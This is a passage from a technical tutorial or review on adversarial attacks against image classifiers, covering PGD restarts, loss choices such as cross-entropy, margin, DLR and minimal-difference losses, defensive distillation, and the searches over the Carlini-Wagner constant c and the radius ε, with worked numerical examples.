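| After the second step | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| After the clip to within ε | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| After the clip to valid pixels | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the first iteration, the gradient for pixel 1 is positive, so the attack darkens it to reduce the loss. The other two gradients are negative, so the attack brightens those pixels. No pixel has moved by more than 0.15 or left the valid range, so neither clip has any effect.

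The second gradient has the opposite sign for pixel 2, so the step returns that pixel to its original value. The step would take pixel 1 to 0.2 below its original value, but the first clip limits the change to 0.15. The first clip also limits the change in pixel 3 to 0.15, which would still make the pixel brighter than white, so the second clip reduces its value to 1. The final perturbation is (−0.15, 0, 0.10). A real attack would now run one more forward pass to check whether the label is t.

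Pixel 3 moved as far as pixel 1 in the first iteration, although its gradient was 40 times smaller. A normalised L2 step of length 0.1 would have produced roughly (0.106, 0.535, 0.902) and left pixel 3 almost unchanged.

### Random starts and restarts

PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, not from the original image. For L∞, the program draws each coordinate of the first perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the resulting pixels to the valid range. One reason for the random start is that, according to the tutorial, a network trained on attacks that always start at the original image can learn a loss surface that is shallow at that image and steep nearby. The gradient would then give little guidance to an attack starting there, but an attack starting at a random nearby point might work well.

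A restart is another complete run from a new random point. In the version Gowal and colleagues describe, the program checks the image after every step, saves any that succeeds and can stop at the first success. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used three starts of 20 iterations each and kept the worst result for each image. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used five starts of 50 iterations each.

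If a single random start succeeds on an image with probability p, then r independent starts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. For p = 0.1, that is 41% with five starts and 88% with twenty. For p = 0.001, it is only 63% even with a thousand. Restarts therefore help most with images on which a single run has a moderate chance of success.

Random restarts have often had a modest effect on published results. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, going from one start to twenty, with 100 iterations each, lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied PGD to the observations of agents moving through a grid. Taking the lowest of the success rates from five random starts reduced the agents' measured success by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with one start. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential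 Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three starts per input raised the attack's success rate but did not change the conclusion of the comparison between the two kinds of attention mechanism.

Averaging success rates over several runs measures how well a single run does on average. To measure the worst case, a study has to count the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeded.

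### The attack inside the training problem

Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD as part of a method for training robust networks. They wanted parameters θ that make the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their true labels y. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. This min-max problem is appealing because its solution would come with a guarantee. If the loss is low enough everywhere in the ball to keep the true class's probability above one half, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label.

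In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. One random start per image is enough, because the program picks a new one each time it uses the image. The update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though a change in θ would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, at a true maximum and for a sufficiently smooth loss, the parameter gradient computed with δ held fixed gives a direction that reduces the maximum loss.

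Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, because common network components make the loss non-smooth at some points and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that the method still makes progress on the adversarial examples it has found, and report that the loss fell steadily during training. But a network trained with a weak inner attack can fail against a stronger one. A wide CIFAR-10 network that they trained on single-step adversarial examples classified 95.1% of such examples correctly, but 0.0% of those from seven-step PGD. The same architecture trained with PGD was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step attack at ε = 8 intensity levels.

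### The claim of a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient, would not find "significantly better local maxima than PGD", and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack. This matters for defence because training against PGD would be of limited use if a slightly different attack could easily find much worse perturbations.

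Their main evidence came from running PGD many times on the same image. They took a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and robust networks, and were much lower on the robust ones.

The runs had found different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The angles between them were close to 90°, as for random directions in a high-dimensional space. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. So there seem to be many separate peaks of similar height. If so, it hardly matters which peak a run reaches, and further searching brings little gain.

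*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a reasonable number of iterations, and partly explains why the maxima have similar values. The analysis covers untrained networks with random weights.

Stevinson and colleagues tested PGD on small linear networks that pass many inputs through a narrow middle layer, for which they could calculate the best perturbation. The perturbations from L2 PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this theoretical optimum, or an angle of roughly 14 to 23 degrees, while random perturbations averaged zero. This suggests that the method works, but a linear network is about the easiest case for a gradient attack.

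### What the clustering leaves open

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist. They found none in a hundred thousand random starts, but this shows only that random starts rarely lead to one. Even small differences in loss among the maxima they did find can matter, because the predicted label may change somewhere within that range. The accuracy of their MNIST network fell by 2.5 percentage points when the number of starts rose from one to twenty.

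The clustering also depends on the network, so it is worth checking on each new model. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran PGD from 10,000 starts on single MNIST images. They had trained the network with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images. For some images, only a few starts reached a loss above 2.30, which means that the true class has a probability below one tenth and another of the ten classes must be ahead. With 200 iterations per start, the network's accuracy was 29.1% after one start and 4.1% after 10,000. The 10,000 starts took up to two million iterations per image, each with one forward and one backward pass. For a network trained entirely on PGD examples, the same increase in starts lowered accuracy only from 92.7% to 88.0%.

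A more basic limitation is that the 100,000 runs behind the histograms all maximised the cross-entropy of the true class by the same kind of step. A search with another loss or step rule could end at different points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the choice of loss greatly affected PGD's success and that no single loss was reliable on its own. The histograms also don't cover targeted attacks, which descend a different loss surface for each target. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, a targeted attack with 40 iterations and one start left the network with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the untargeted attack with the same number of iterations and starts.

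Tests on their CIFAR-10 network show how far off the conjecture was. Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary PGD with 180 starts of 1,000 iterations and got an accuracy of 44.51%. With the same total number of iterations but a separate loss for each wrong class, they got 44.05%, a difference of about 46 images in 10,000. On the MNIST network, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, with an accuracy of 88.21% against 88.43%. The conjecture was nearly right for these two networks, though that falls short of universality.

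### What a PGD result means

A successful targeted PGD attack produces an image that lies within ε of the original and that the network labels as t, both of which anyone can check. The size of the perturbation adds little information, because the update isn't designed to minimize it. After the label has changed, the attack keeps lowering the loss until it stops running, and the sign step pushes many pixels to the limit. In the tutorial, most perturbations had already reached the edge of the ball, so further iterations made almost no difference. An image that needs a change of only 1/255 may end up with changes of 8/255 because the attacker set ε to 8/255.

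Liang and colleagues point out that the usual radii are much larger than an attack needs for many images. The ball then contains many successful perturbations, and which one the attack finds depends on the loss and the algorithm. Two PGD images that look quite different may therefore reflect the same weakness.

A failure is harder to interpret, since the ball may contain no adversarial example or the search may have missed one. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a software guide, includes an example of the second case. It runs the same targeted attack on five CIFAR-10 images through three implementations, all with ε = 0.2, ten iterations and a step size of 0.02. Two implementations succeed on all five images, and the third succeeds on one. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the radius for all five images, and the third implementation's search missed them for four.

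Each result also applies to a single radius. A perturbation that works within 0.1 is still allowed at 0.2, so the true success rate can't fall as ε grows, but the measured rate can fall because changing the radius changes the path of the search. Liang and colleagues add that the model with the highest robust accuracy at one radius may not have the highest at another, and they found no rigorous justification for the common L∞ radius of 0.03.

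No classifier can be robust once ε reaches 0.5 under L∞, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing the network only with the fast gradient sign method.

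## The loss function and the two meanings of "CW"

The Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD differ in the loss they minimize and in how they keep the perturbation small. An attacker can choose these separately. PGD needs only a loss with a gradient, so it can use the margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| | Penalty on the perturbation's size | Fixed radius ε with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | L-BFGS attack | Standard PGD |
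| Margin loss | Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD with margin loss |

PGD with margin loss uses the same update as targeted PGD, but with the margin loss f in place of cross-entropy. It has no distance term, so it needs no trade-off constant c and no outer search for one. When the confidence parameter κ is 0, the loss is flat once the target class leads, so the image stops moving. With a larger κ, PGD keeps pushing the image further into the target class.

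### The two gradients

The slope of the target's cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, less 1 for the target:

∂L/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ for i ≠ t, and ∂L/∂Zₜ = Fₜ − 1

Let r be the highest-scoring class other than t. Above its floor, the margin loss is Zᵣ − Zₜ, so its slope is 1 in Zᵣ, −1 in Zₜ and 0 in every other class's score.

The chain rule turns these into gradients with respect to the pixels. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the cross-entropy gradient can be written as a sum over the target's rivals:

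∇L = Σᵢ≠ₜ Fᵢ (∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ)
∇f = ∇Zᵣ − ∇Zₜ

Cross-entropy raises the target class's score relative to all other classes, weighting each by its probability, while the margin loss raises it relative to only the highest-scoring other class. The two gradients point in nearly the same direction when one other class holds nearly all the remaining probability, but they can point in quite different directions when many classes share it.

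The attacker has the same choice of loss in an untargeted attack. The margin loss is then the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the attacker reduces it.

### What happens when the logits grow

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, so the new network is just as robust as the old one. But the slopes of the losses can change a lot. The table shows these slopes for the photograph with logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship".

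| Loss | Slopes at (2, 1, 0) | Slopes at (200, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for "cat" (untargeted) | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | all smaller than 10⁻⁴³ |
| Cross-entropy for "ship" (targeted) | (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) | (1.00, 0.00, −1.00) |
| Margin loss for "ship" | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |

The untargeted gradient vanishes in 32-bit arithmetic. The probability of "cat" rounds to 1, so its computed slope is exactly 0. The other two slopes either round to zero as well or are likely to do so during the backward pass. PGD's sign step still works when the gradient is small, but not when it is zero.

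The exact gradient of the targeted cross-entropy doesn't vanish here, but a program can lose it by computing the probabilities before the loss. The probability of "ship" is e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero along with its gradient, and taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't recover either. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids the problem.

The margin loss's gradient with respect to the logits stays the same. The logits now respond 100 times as strongly to each pixel, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is 100 times longer but has the same direction. PGD's sign and normalised steps don't depend on the gradient's length, so they are unchanged. In the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, dividing c by 100 gives exactly the same objective as before, so the search for c compensates for the change.

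Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The margin loss is less vulnerable, but its size also depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too.

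### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of oversized logits is defensive distillation, the defence that the Carlini-Wagner attack was designed to break. Papernot and McDaniel, who introduced the method with colleagues, describe it in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). The defender trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, then uses its output probabilities as new labels for the training images. The defender trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature, then resets the temperature to 1 after training.

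That last step makes the logits too large for the softmax. If T is 100 and training requires a lead of 5 after the division, the network has to learn a lead of 500 before it. Without the division, the softmax receives the full 500. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner report that the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5% against distilled networks. The original evaluation used a Jacobian-based attack, which changes only the few pixels with the most influence on the target class. Its success rate on MNIST fell from 97% to 0.45%. Papernot and McDaniel then tried the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3, and its success rate fell from 88.03% to below 1.5% at T = 100.

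Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks failed for different reasons:

- **L-BFGS** minimised cross-entropy, and its gradient rounded to zero. It worked again when they divided the logits by T or switched to the margin loss.
- **The Jacobian-based attack** existed in two versions. The one that used probabilities lost its gradient in the same way. The one that used logits failed because it treated every logit as equally important. If changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but also raised that of a hopelessly unlikely class by 15, the attack left the pixel alone. Larger logits made this worse.
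- **The fast gradient sign method** also had a zero gradient at first, but it still failed after they divided the logits by T. They could not explain why.

Using logits is therefore not enough. The margin loss works partly because it leaves out classes that have no chance of becoming the label.

Carlini and Wagner had already repaired the Jacobian-based attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). They divided the logits by T before taking gradients of the probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached the chosen target on 96.4% of images against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

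The three attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the mean distance they needed for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a fair summary for MNIST, where they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and mean L2 distance (correlation −0.05). It is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances grew by roughly 80% with distillation, although they remained small.

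Papernot and McDaniel concluded only that distillation mitigates the two attacks they tested, which is less than the later history suggests they claimed. Their measurements hold up. Carlini and Wagner saw the same fall in the Jacobian-based attack's success when they repeated the experiment, and they also had trouble with the fast gradient sign method, which agrees with the note's main result. The mistake was to infer from two failed attacks that adversarial examples had become rare or distant, when most of them still existed and were about as close to the original inputs as before.

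### One label, two attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested their robust networks with white-box attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper. They explain that they use its loss function "and minimize it using PGD", and they label the result CW, or CW+ when κ = 50. Later papers have often copied the label without the explanation.

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) prints the original objective, including the distance term and the constant c, in its section on the "C&W attack". It then explains that its experiments follow earlier code that runs PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. This attack has no constant c, so the paper doesn't give a value for it. The settings are ε = 0.031, a step size of 0.003, 30 steps and κ = 50.

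A more recent example is *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making image-and-text models more robust. The main text calls one of its tests "the Carlini & Wagner (C&W) attack" and cites the original paper. The attack runs "within a PGD framework", with a fixed step size and a projection onto the L∞ ball, but this detail appears only in the supplement. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "PGD-cw", which is better because it names both the algorithm and the loss.

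PGD with margin loss tests only one radius, while the original attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation. A reader who confuses the two may wrongly conclude that a model has withstood that search.

Readers can tell which attack a paper used by checking in the methods section how the perturbation was limited. A step size, a number of steps and a projection or clip to within ε mean PGD with margin loss. A starting value for c, a number of search steps over c and an optimiser's learning rate mean the Carlini-Wagner attack. The name and citation are not reliable evidence, and Huang and colleagues' paper shows that the printed objective isn't either. An ε alone doesn't identify PGD, because a researcher can run the original Carlini-Wagner attack and then count how many of its distances fall below ε. If the paper describes neither a search over c nor a projection, readers can tell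 only from the code.

### Which loss makes PGD stronger

Mądry and colleagues' own results slightly favour cross-entropy. Most later comparisons favour the margin loss. In the table, lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Comparison | Steps (cross-entropy / margin) | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 40 / 40 | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 / 30 | 45.8% | 46.8% |
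| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 30 | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| Croce and Hein, mean of 43 models | equal | 54.84% | 50.42% |

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues gave the margin loss ten more steps than cross-entropy, and it still fooled the model less often. Raising κ to 50 on MNIST barely changed the model's accuracy, which was 93.9%. The gaps between the two losses are small, though, at about 80 images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 100 out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

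The row from Huang and colleagues is for a network with standard adversarial training. They tested ten training configurations on each of two architectures. In all 20 cases, accuracy was lower under the margin loss than under 100-step PGD, by 0.1 to 4.1 points, even though the margin-loss attack used fewer steps and a slightly smaller radius (0.031 rather than 8/255).

Croce and Hein's average covers the most models. It comes from PGD with momentum and a fixed step size of ε/4, the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy. The average gap of 4.4 points may not be typical, since a few models on which cross-entropy fails badly could account for much of it. For models trained to resist L2 perturbations, Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

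These results are compatible if the better loss depends on the model, and the gradient formulas suggest one reason why it might. The two losses should behave alike when one rival is much more probable than the others, and differ when many rivals share the probability. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence, reporting each model's average confidence on adversarial examples and its accuracy under PGD and under PGD with margin loss at ε = 1/255, averaged over 15 datasets.

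| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA-ZSR | 58% | 40.84% | 40.26% | 0.58 |
| TeCoA | 51% | 38.51% | 37.57% | 0.94 |
| PMG-AFT | 50% | 41.66% | 40.55% | 1.11 |
| AGFT | 21% | 46.57% | 43.06% | 3.51 |

The less confident the model, the more accuracy it loses when the attacker switches to the margin loss. AGFT trains the network towards softer probabilities, so a cross-entropy attack on it is probably spread over many classes. If so, the problem is the opposite of the one with distillation, where the network was too confident. But the pattern comes from only four models, and Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

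AGFT leads under both losses, but its lead over GLADIATOR, the strongest rival under PGD, shrinks from 3.1 points under PGD to 0.6 under C&W. Cui and colleagues had no access to GLADIATOR's code and took its results from the original publication, so the two "C&W" figures may come from attacks with different settings, or even from different attacks.

### Later losses built on logits

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that ignores the scale of the logits altogether. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another gap between logits:

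DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here y is the true class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker maximises the loss, which lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive once it is misclassified. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 or adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

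The targeted version compares the true class with the target:

DLR(x, y, t) = −( Z_y − Zₜ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎) )

This loss becomes positive when the target class t scores higher than the true class, even if a third class scores higher than both. That is enough for an attacker who wants any error, and Croce and Hein use the loss this way, trying nine targets in turn. It is less useful to an attacker who needs the label t, because the model may still output the third class.

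With the fixed step size of ε/4, DLR was no better on average than the margin loss, leaving models at 50.47% accuracy against 50.42%. With Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, DLR was better by about one point, at 48.53% against 49.46%. Cross-entropy was well behind at 54.00%. The stronger argument for DLR is its reliability, since on individual models the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

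*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a different weakness of the margin loss, which matters in targeted attacks. The loss pushes down only the leading rival, so two rivals can alternate in the lead. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 3.0, "dog" 2.9 and "ship", the target, 2.5. A step that lowers "cat" by 0.2 may raise "dog" by 0.2, putting "dog" ahead at 3.1. The next step may do the reverse, and "ship" never gets the highest logit. This seems to be common. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, 226 of 512 images had some radius at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times during the attack.

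Their minimal-difference loss counts every class that is ahead of the target:

MD(x, t) = Σᵢ max( Zᵢ + d − Zₜ , 0 )

The tiny constant d (10⁻¹⁵) handles ties. In the example, the slopes are 1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −2 for "ship", so the attack pushes "cat" and "dog" down together. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not push down classes already below the target.

Lin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 100 iterations with each loss. Among the older losses, the margin loss was the best on six of seven CIFAR-10 models and on the ImageNet model. The new loss beat the best older loss on every model. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples, and across all settings the gain ranged from 0.5% to 12.3%. These are relative increases in the number of successes, not percentage points. The new loss adds almost no running time, because the loss is a trivial part of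 the computation. On one model, a batch of 512 images took 26.8 seconds with the new loss and 26.9 with the margin loss.

A weaker loss can still succeed on images that a better one misses. For every 10,000 images tested on the one CIFAR-10 model where cross-entropy beat the margin loss, the minimal-difference loss succeeded on an average of 363 that the margin loss missed, but it missed 86 on which the margin loss succeeded.

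Lin and colleagues also changed how the attack keeps the image within the ball. PGD ignores the projection when it computes its gradient, so the projection may immediately undo some of a step's changes to the pixels. Their constrained gradient descent lets the image leave the ball for a while and adds a penalty for the squared distance by which each pixel value exceeds its limits. The penalty gains weight if the image strays too far. When both attacks used the minimal-difference loss, constrained gradient descent found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD. It was also 11% to 19% faster than the Auto-PGD attacks, although Lin and colleagues tuned some of its settings separately for each defence.

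## The outer search for the trade-off constant and the smallest radius

Each run of the Carlini-Wagner attack uses one value of the trade-off constant c, and each run of PGD uses one radius ε. One run of either attack is not enough to find the smallest perturbation that works, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* uses as the measure of a model's robustness on an image. Finding it requires an outer search, which repeats the Carlini-Wagner attack with several values of c or PGD with several radii.

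A researcher who only needs success rates at one radius can skip the search over ε. The search over c is still necessary, because the wrong c can make the Carlini-Wagner attack fail or return a needlessly large perturbation.

### A linear example

Suppose the attacker can change two pixels and ignores the limits on pixel values. The leading class is ahead of the target by

5 − (3, 4)·δ = 5 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

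and a tie counts as success. The lead falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), by 5 for each unit of L2 distance. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(5 − (3, 4)·δ, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2δ − c(3, 4), which is zero at δ = (c/2)(3, 4), a perturbation of length 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the solution is (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, and the attack fails because the target is still behind by 2.5. With c = 0.4, the solution just reaches the boundary, and it stays there for any larger c.

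The best perturbation for L2 PGD is ε(0.6, 0.8), which uses the whole radius in the same direction. It leaves a lead of 5 − 5ε, so the attack succeeds only if ε is at least 1.

The threshold for ε is the distance the researcher wants to know, while the threshold for c is a trade-off weight that depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the nearest adversarial example at distance 1 but raises the threshold for c to 40.

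The threshold for c also depends on how the objective measures distance. If the objective uses the length instead of its square, the threshold is 0.2. Below that, the best perturbation is zero, because each unit of length adds 1 to the objective and subtracts only 5c. Carlini and Wagner write the general problem with a plain norm but square the length in their final L2 attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses the squared form, with a binary search for c.

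### Searching over c

Szegedy and colleagues had already used a line search over c for their L-BFGS attack. Their c multiplies the perturbation's size, so the useful value is the largest one that still gives the target label, although they describe the search as one for the minimum c. They note that this method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks.

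Their search also had to be precise, because cross-entropy has no cut-off and a badly chosen c therefore gives a needlessly large perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice was often the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, and they look for it with a "modified binary search". They don't explain the modification, but an ordinary binary search needs an upper limit and would be slow here. In one experiment they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and a search starting from 10¹⁰ would take about 35 halvings to get down to 0.4. Common implementations multiply c by ten after each failure until the attack succeeds, then bisect by repeatedly trying the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

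The table applies this rule to the linear example, starting from c = 0.01 and assuming that each run finds the exact minimum.

| Trial | c | Length of δ | Remaining lead | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 4.88 | Failure | Multiply by 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.75 | Failure | Multiply by 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Success | Bisect |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | Success | Bisect |
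| 5 | 0.325 | 0.81 | 0.94 | Failure | Bisect |
| 6 | 0.438 | 1 | 0 | Success | Bisect |
| 7 | 0.381 | 0.95 | 0.23 | Failure | Bisect |
| 8 | 0.409 | 1 | 0 | Success | Stop |

The third trial already finds the smallest perturbation. The other five trials bring c closer to 0.4 without reducing the distance. On a real network, such trials can reduce the distance, because the optimiser's path depends on c.

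For their L0 and L∞ attacks, Carlini and Wagner use a simpler rule. They start with a very low c, such as 10⁻⁴, double it after each failure and stop at the first success. They give up if c passes a ceiling such as 10¹⁰, so they try at most 47 values. In the linear example, the rule succeeds on the 13th trial, at c = 0.4096. If the first trial fails, the final c is less than twice the smallest c that works, so with a threshold of 0.4 the search always stops below 0.8.

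Carlini's released code for the L0 attack starts c at 0.001, doubles it after each failure and stops at two million, so it tries at most 31 values. To save time, it starts each new value of c from the image that the previous value reached, and it carries c over from one round of pixel elimination to the next. An option halves c before each new round, but it is off by default for speed, so c can only rise during an attack.

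### Searching over ε

PGD needs a search of its own before it can report a smallest distance. Cinà and colleagues describe the version they use in AttackBench:

1. Run the attack at a starting radius.
2. Double ε after a failure or halve it after a success, until there is one radius that fails and one that succeeds.
3. Try the midpoint between the largest failing radius and the smallest successful one, and repeat until the trials run out.
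4. Return the smallest successful perturbation.

In the linear example, a search that starts at ε = 0.3 goes as follows. A negative lead means that the target is ahead.

| Trial | ε | Remaining lead | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | Failure | Double |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | Failure | Double |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1 | Success | Bisect |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Failure | Bisect |
| 5 | 1.05 | −0.25 | Success | Bisect |
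| 6 | 0.975 | 0.13 | Failure | Bisect |
| 7 | 1.0125 | −0.06 | Success | Bisect |
| 8 | 0.994 | 0.03 | Failure | Stop |

The result is 1.0125, which is 1.25% too large. A search that started at 3 would halve the radius twice, to 1.5 and 0.75, then bisect between those values.

Here the later trials do improve the answer, from 1.2 to 1.0125. The Carlini-Wagner attack shrinks the perturbation during each run, but PGD tends to use the whole radius, so its precision has to come from the outer search. AttackBench can recover some precision by storing the successful image closest to the original during each trial, so the distance it records can be smaller than the trial's radius.

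Cinà and colleagues allow ten trials per image and start at ε = 1 for L2 and 1/255 for L∞. If an image needs an L∞ change of eight intensity levels, the fourth trial is the first to succeed. The remaining six trials narrow the range from four levels to a sixteenth of a level, which is finer than a stored image can represent.

Each image needs its own search, so the images in a batch soon need different radii. Only one of the six attack libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested supports this.

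Carlini and Wagner also searched over ε when they compared their L∞ attack with the iterated sign method, PGD's close predecessor. They kept the step size at 1/256 and reported the smallest successful radius. At that step size, reaching the edge of the ball takes at least eight iterations at ε = 1/32 and 64 at ε = 0.25, so an iteration count that is sufficient at a small radius may be too low at a larger one.

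#### When a run fails by mistake

Bisection assumes that if PGD fails at one radius, no smaller radius will work. That would be true of a perfect attack, but PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Suppose PGD gets stuck at ε = 1.2 in the linear example's search. The program doubles the radius to 2.4, succeeds, and from then on tries only radii between 1.2 and 2.4. Even if every later run is perfect, the reported distance will be at least 20% too large unless a run happens to pass through a closer adversarial example.

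The same mistake does less damage in the search over c. If the attack wrongly fails at c = 1, the search moves on to c = 10, where an exact solver would still find the perturbation of length 1. The mistake pushes the search toward larger constants but puts no lower limit on the distance. It can still matter on a network, because gradient descent tends to find larger perturbations when c is large.

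### Why a large c harms gradient descent but not an exact solver

Let δ* be the perturbation that minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective for some c. Suppose that κ = 0 and that δ* succeeds, so its margin loss is zero. If c increases, the objective at δ* is still ‖δ*‖₂², because c multiplies zero. The objective at every other perturbation stays the same or rises, so δ* remains a minimiser.

This argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks. If a solver could always find the global minimum, any sufficiently large c would give the smallest successful perturbation, and success at one c would guarantee success at every larger c. A binary search over c relies on that guarantee.

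Gradient descent has no such guarantee, because it approaches the minimum in steps. In the linear example, with a step size of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent has length 0.02 if c is 0.4 and length 5 if c is 100. The longer step lands far beyond the boundary, where the margin loss is zero and only the distance term acts, shrinking the perturbation by 2% per step. Returning to the boundary takes about 80 steps, and crossing it causes another large jump.

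The overshoot does little harm here because the perturbation shrinks along the same straight line, and the program can store a successful perturbation of length 1.01 on the way back. On a network, the first jump may land in a region from which the shortest way back leads to a part of the boundary farther from the original input.

Adam limits the size of each step, so a large c doesn't cause the same jump, but the early steps still largely ignore distance. Suppose changing the left half of an image reduces the target's deficit quickly at first and then less and less, while changing the right half works more steadily and needs a smaller total change. With a moderate c, the distance term restrains the changes on the left once they reduce the deficit too little for the distance they add, whereas with a very large c the optimiser keeps making them.

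Adam may also return slowly towards the original image after crossing the boundary, because it divides its steps by the size of recent gradients. A large c makes the gradients before the crossing very large, so the distance term's much smaller gradient then produces only tiny steps back.

#### How sensitive the attack is to c

Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of the constant c on MNIST, using the margin loss and values of c spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. Below c = 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above c = 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations became larger. The useful values therefore lay between about 0.1 and 1.

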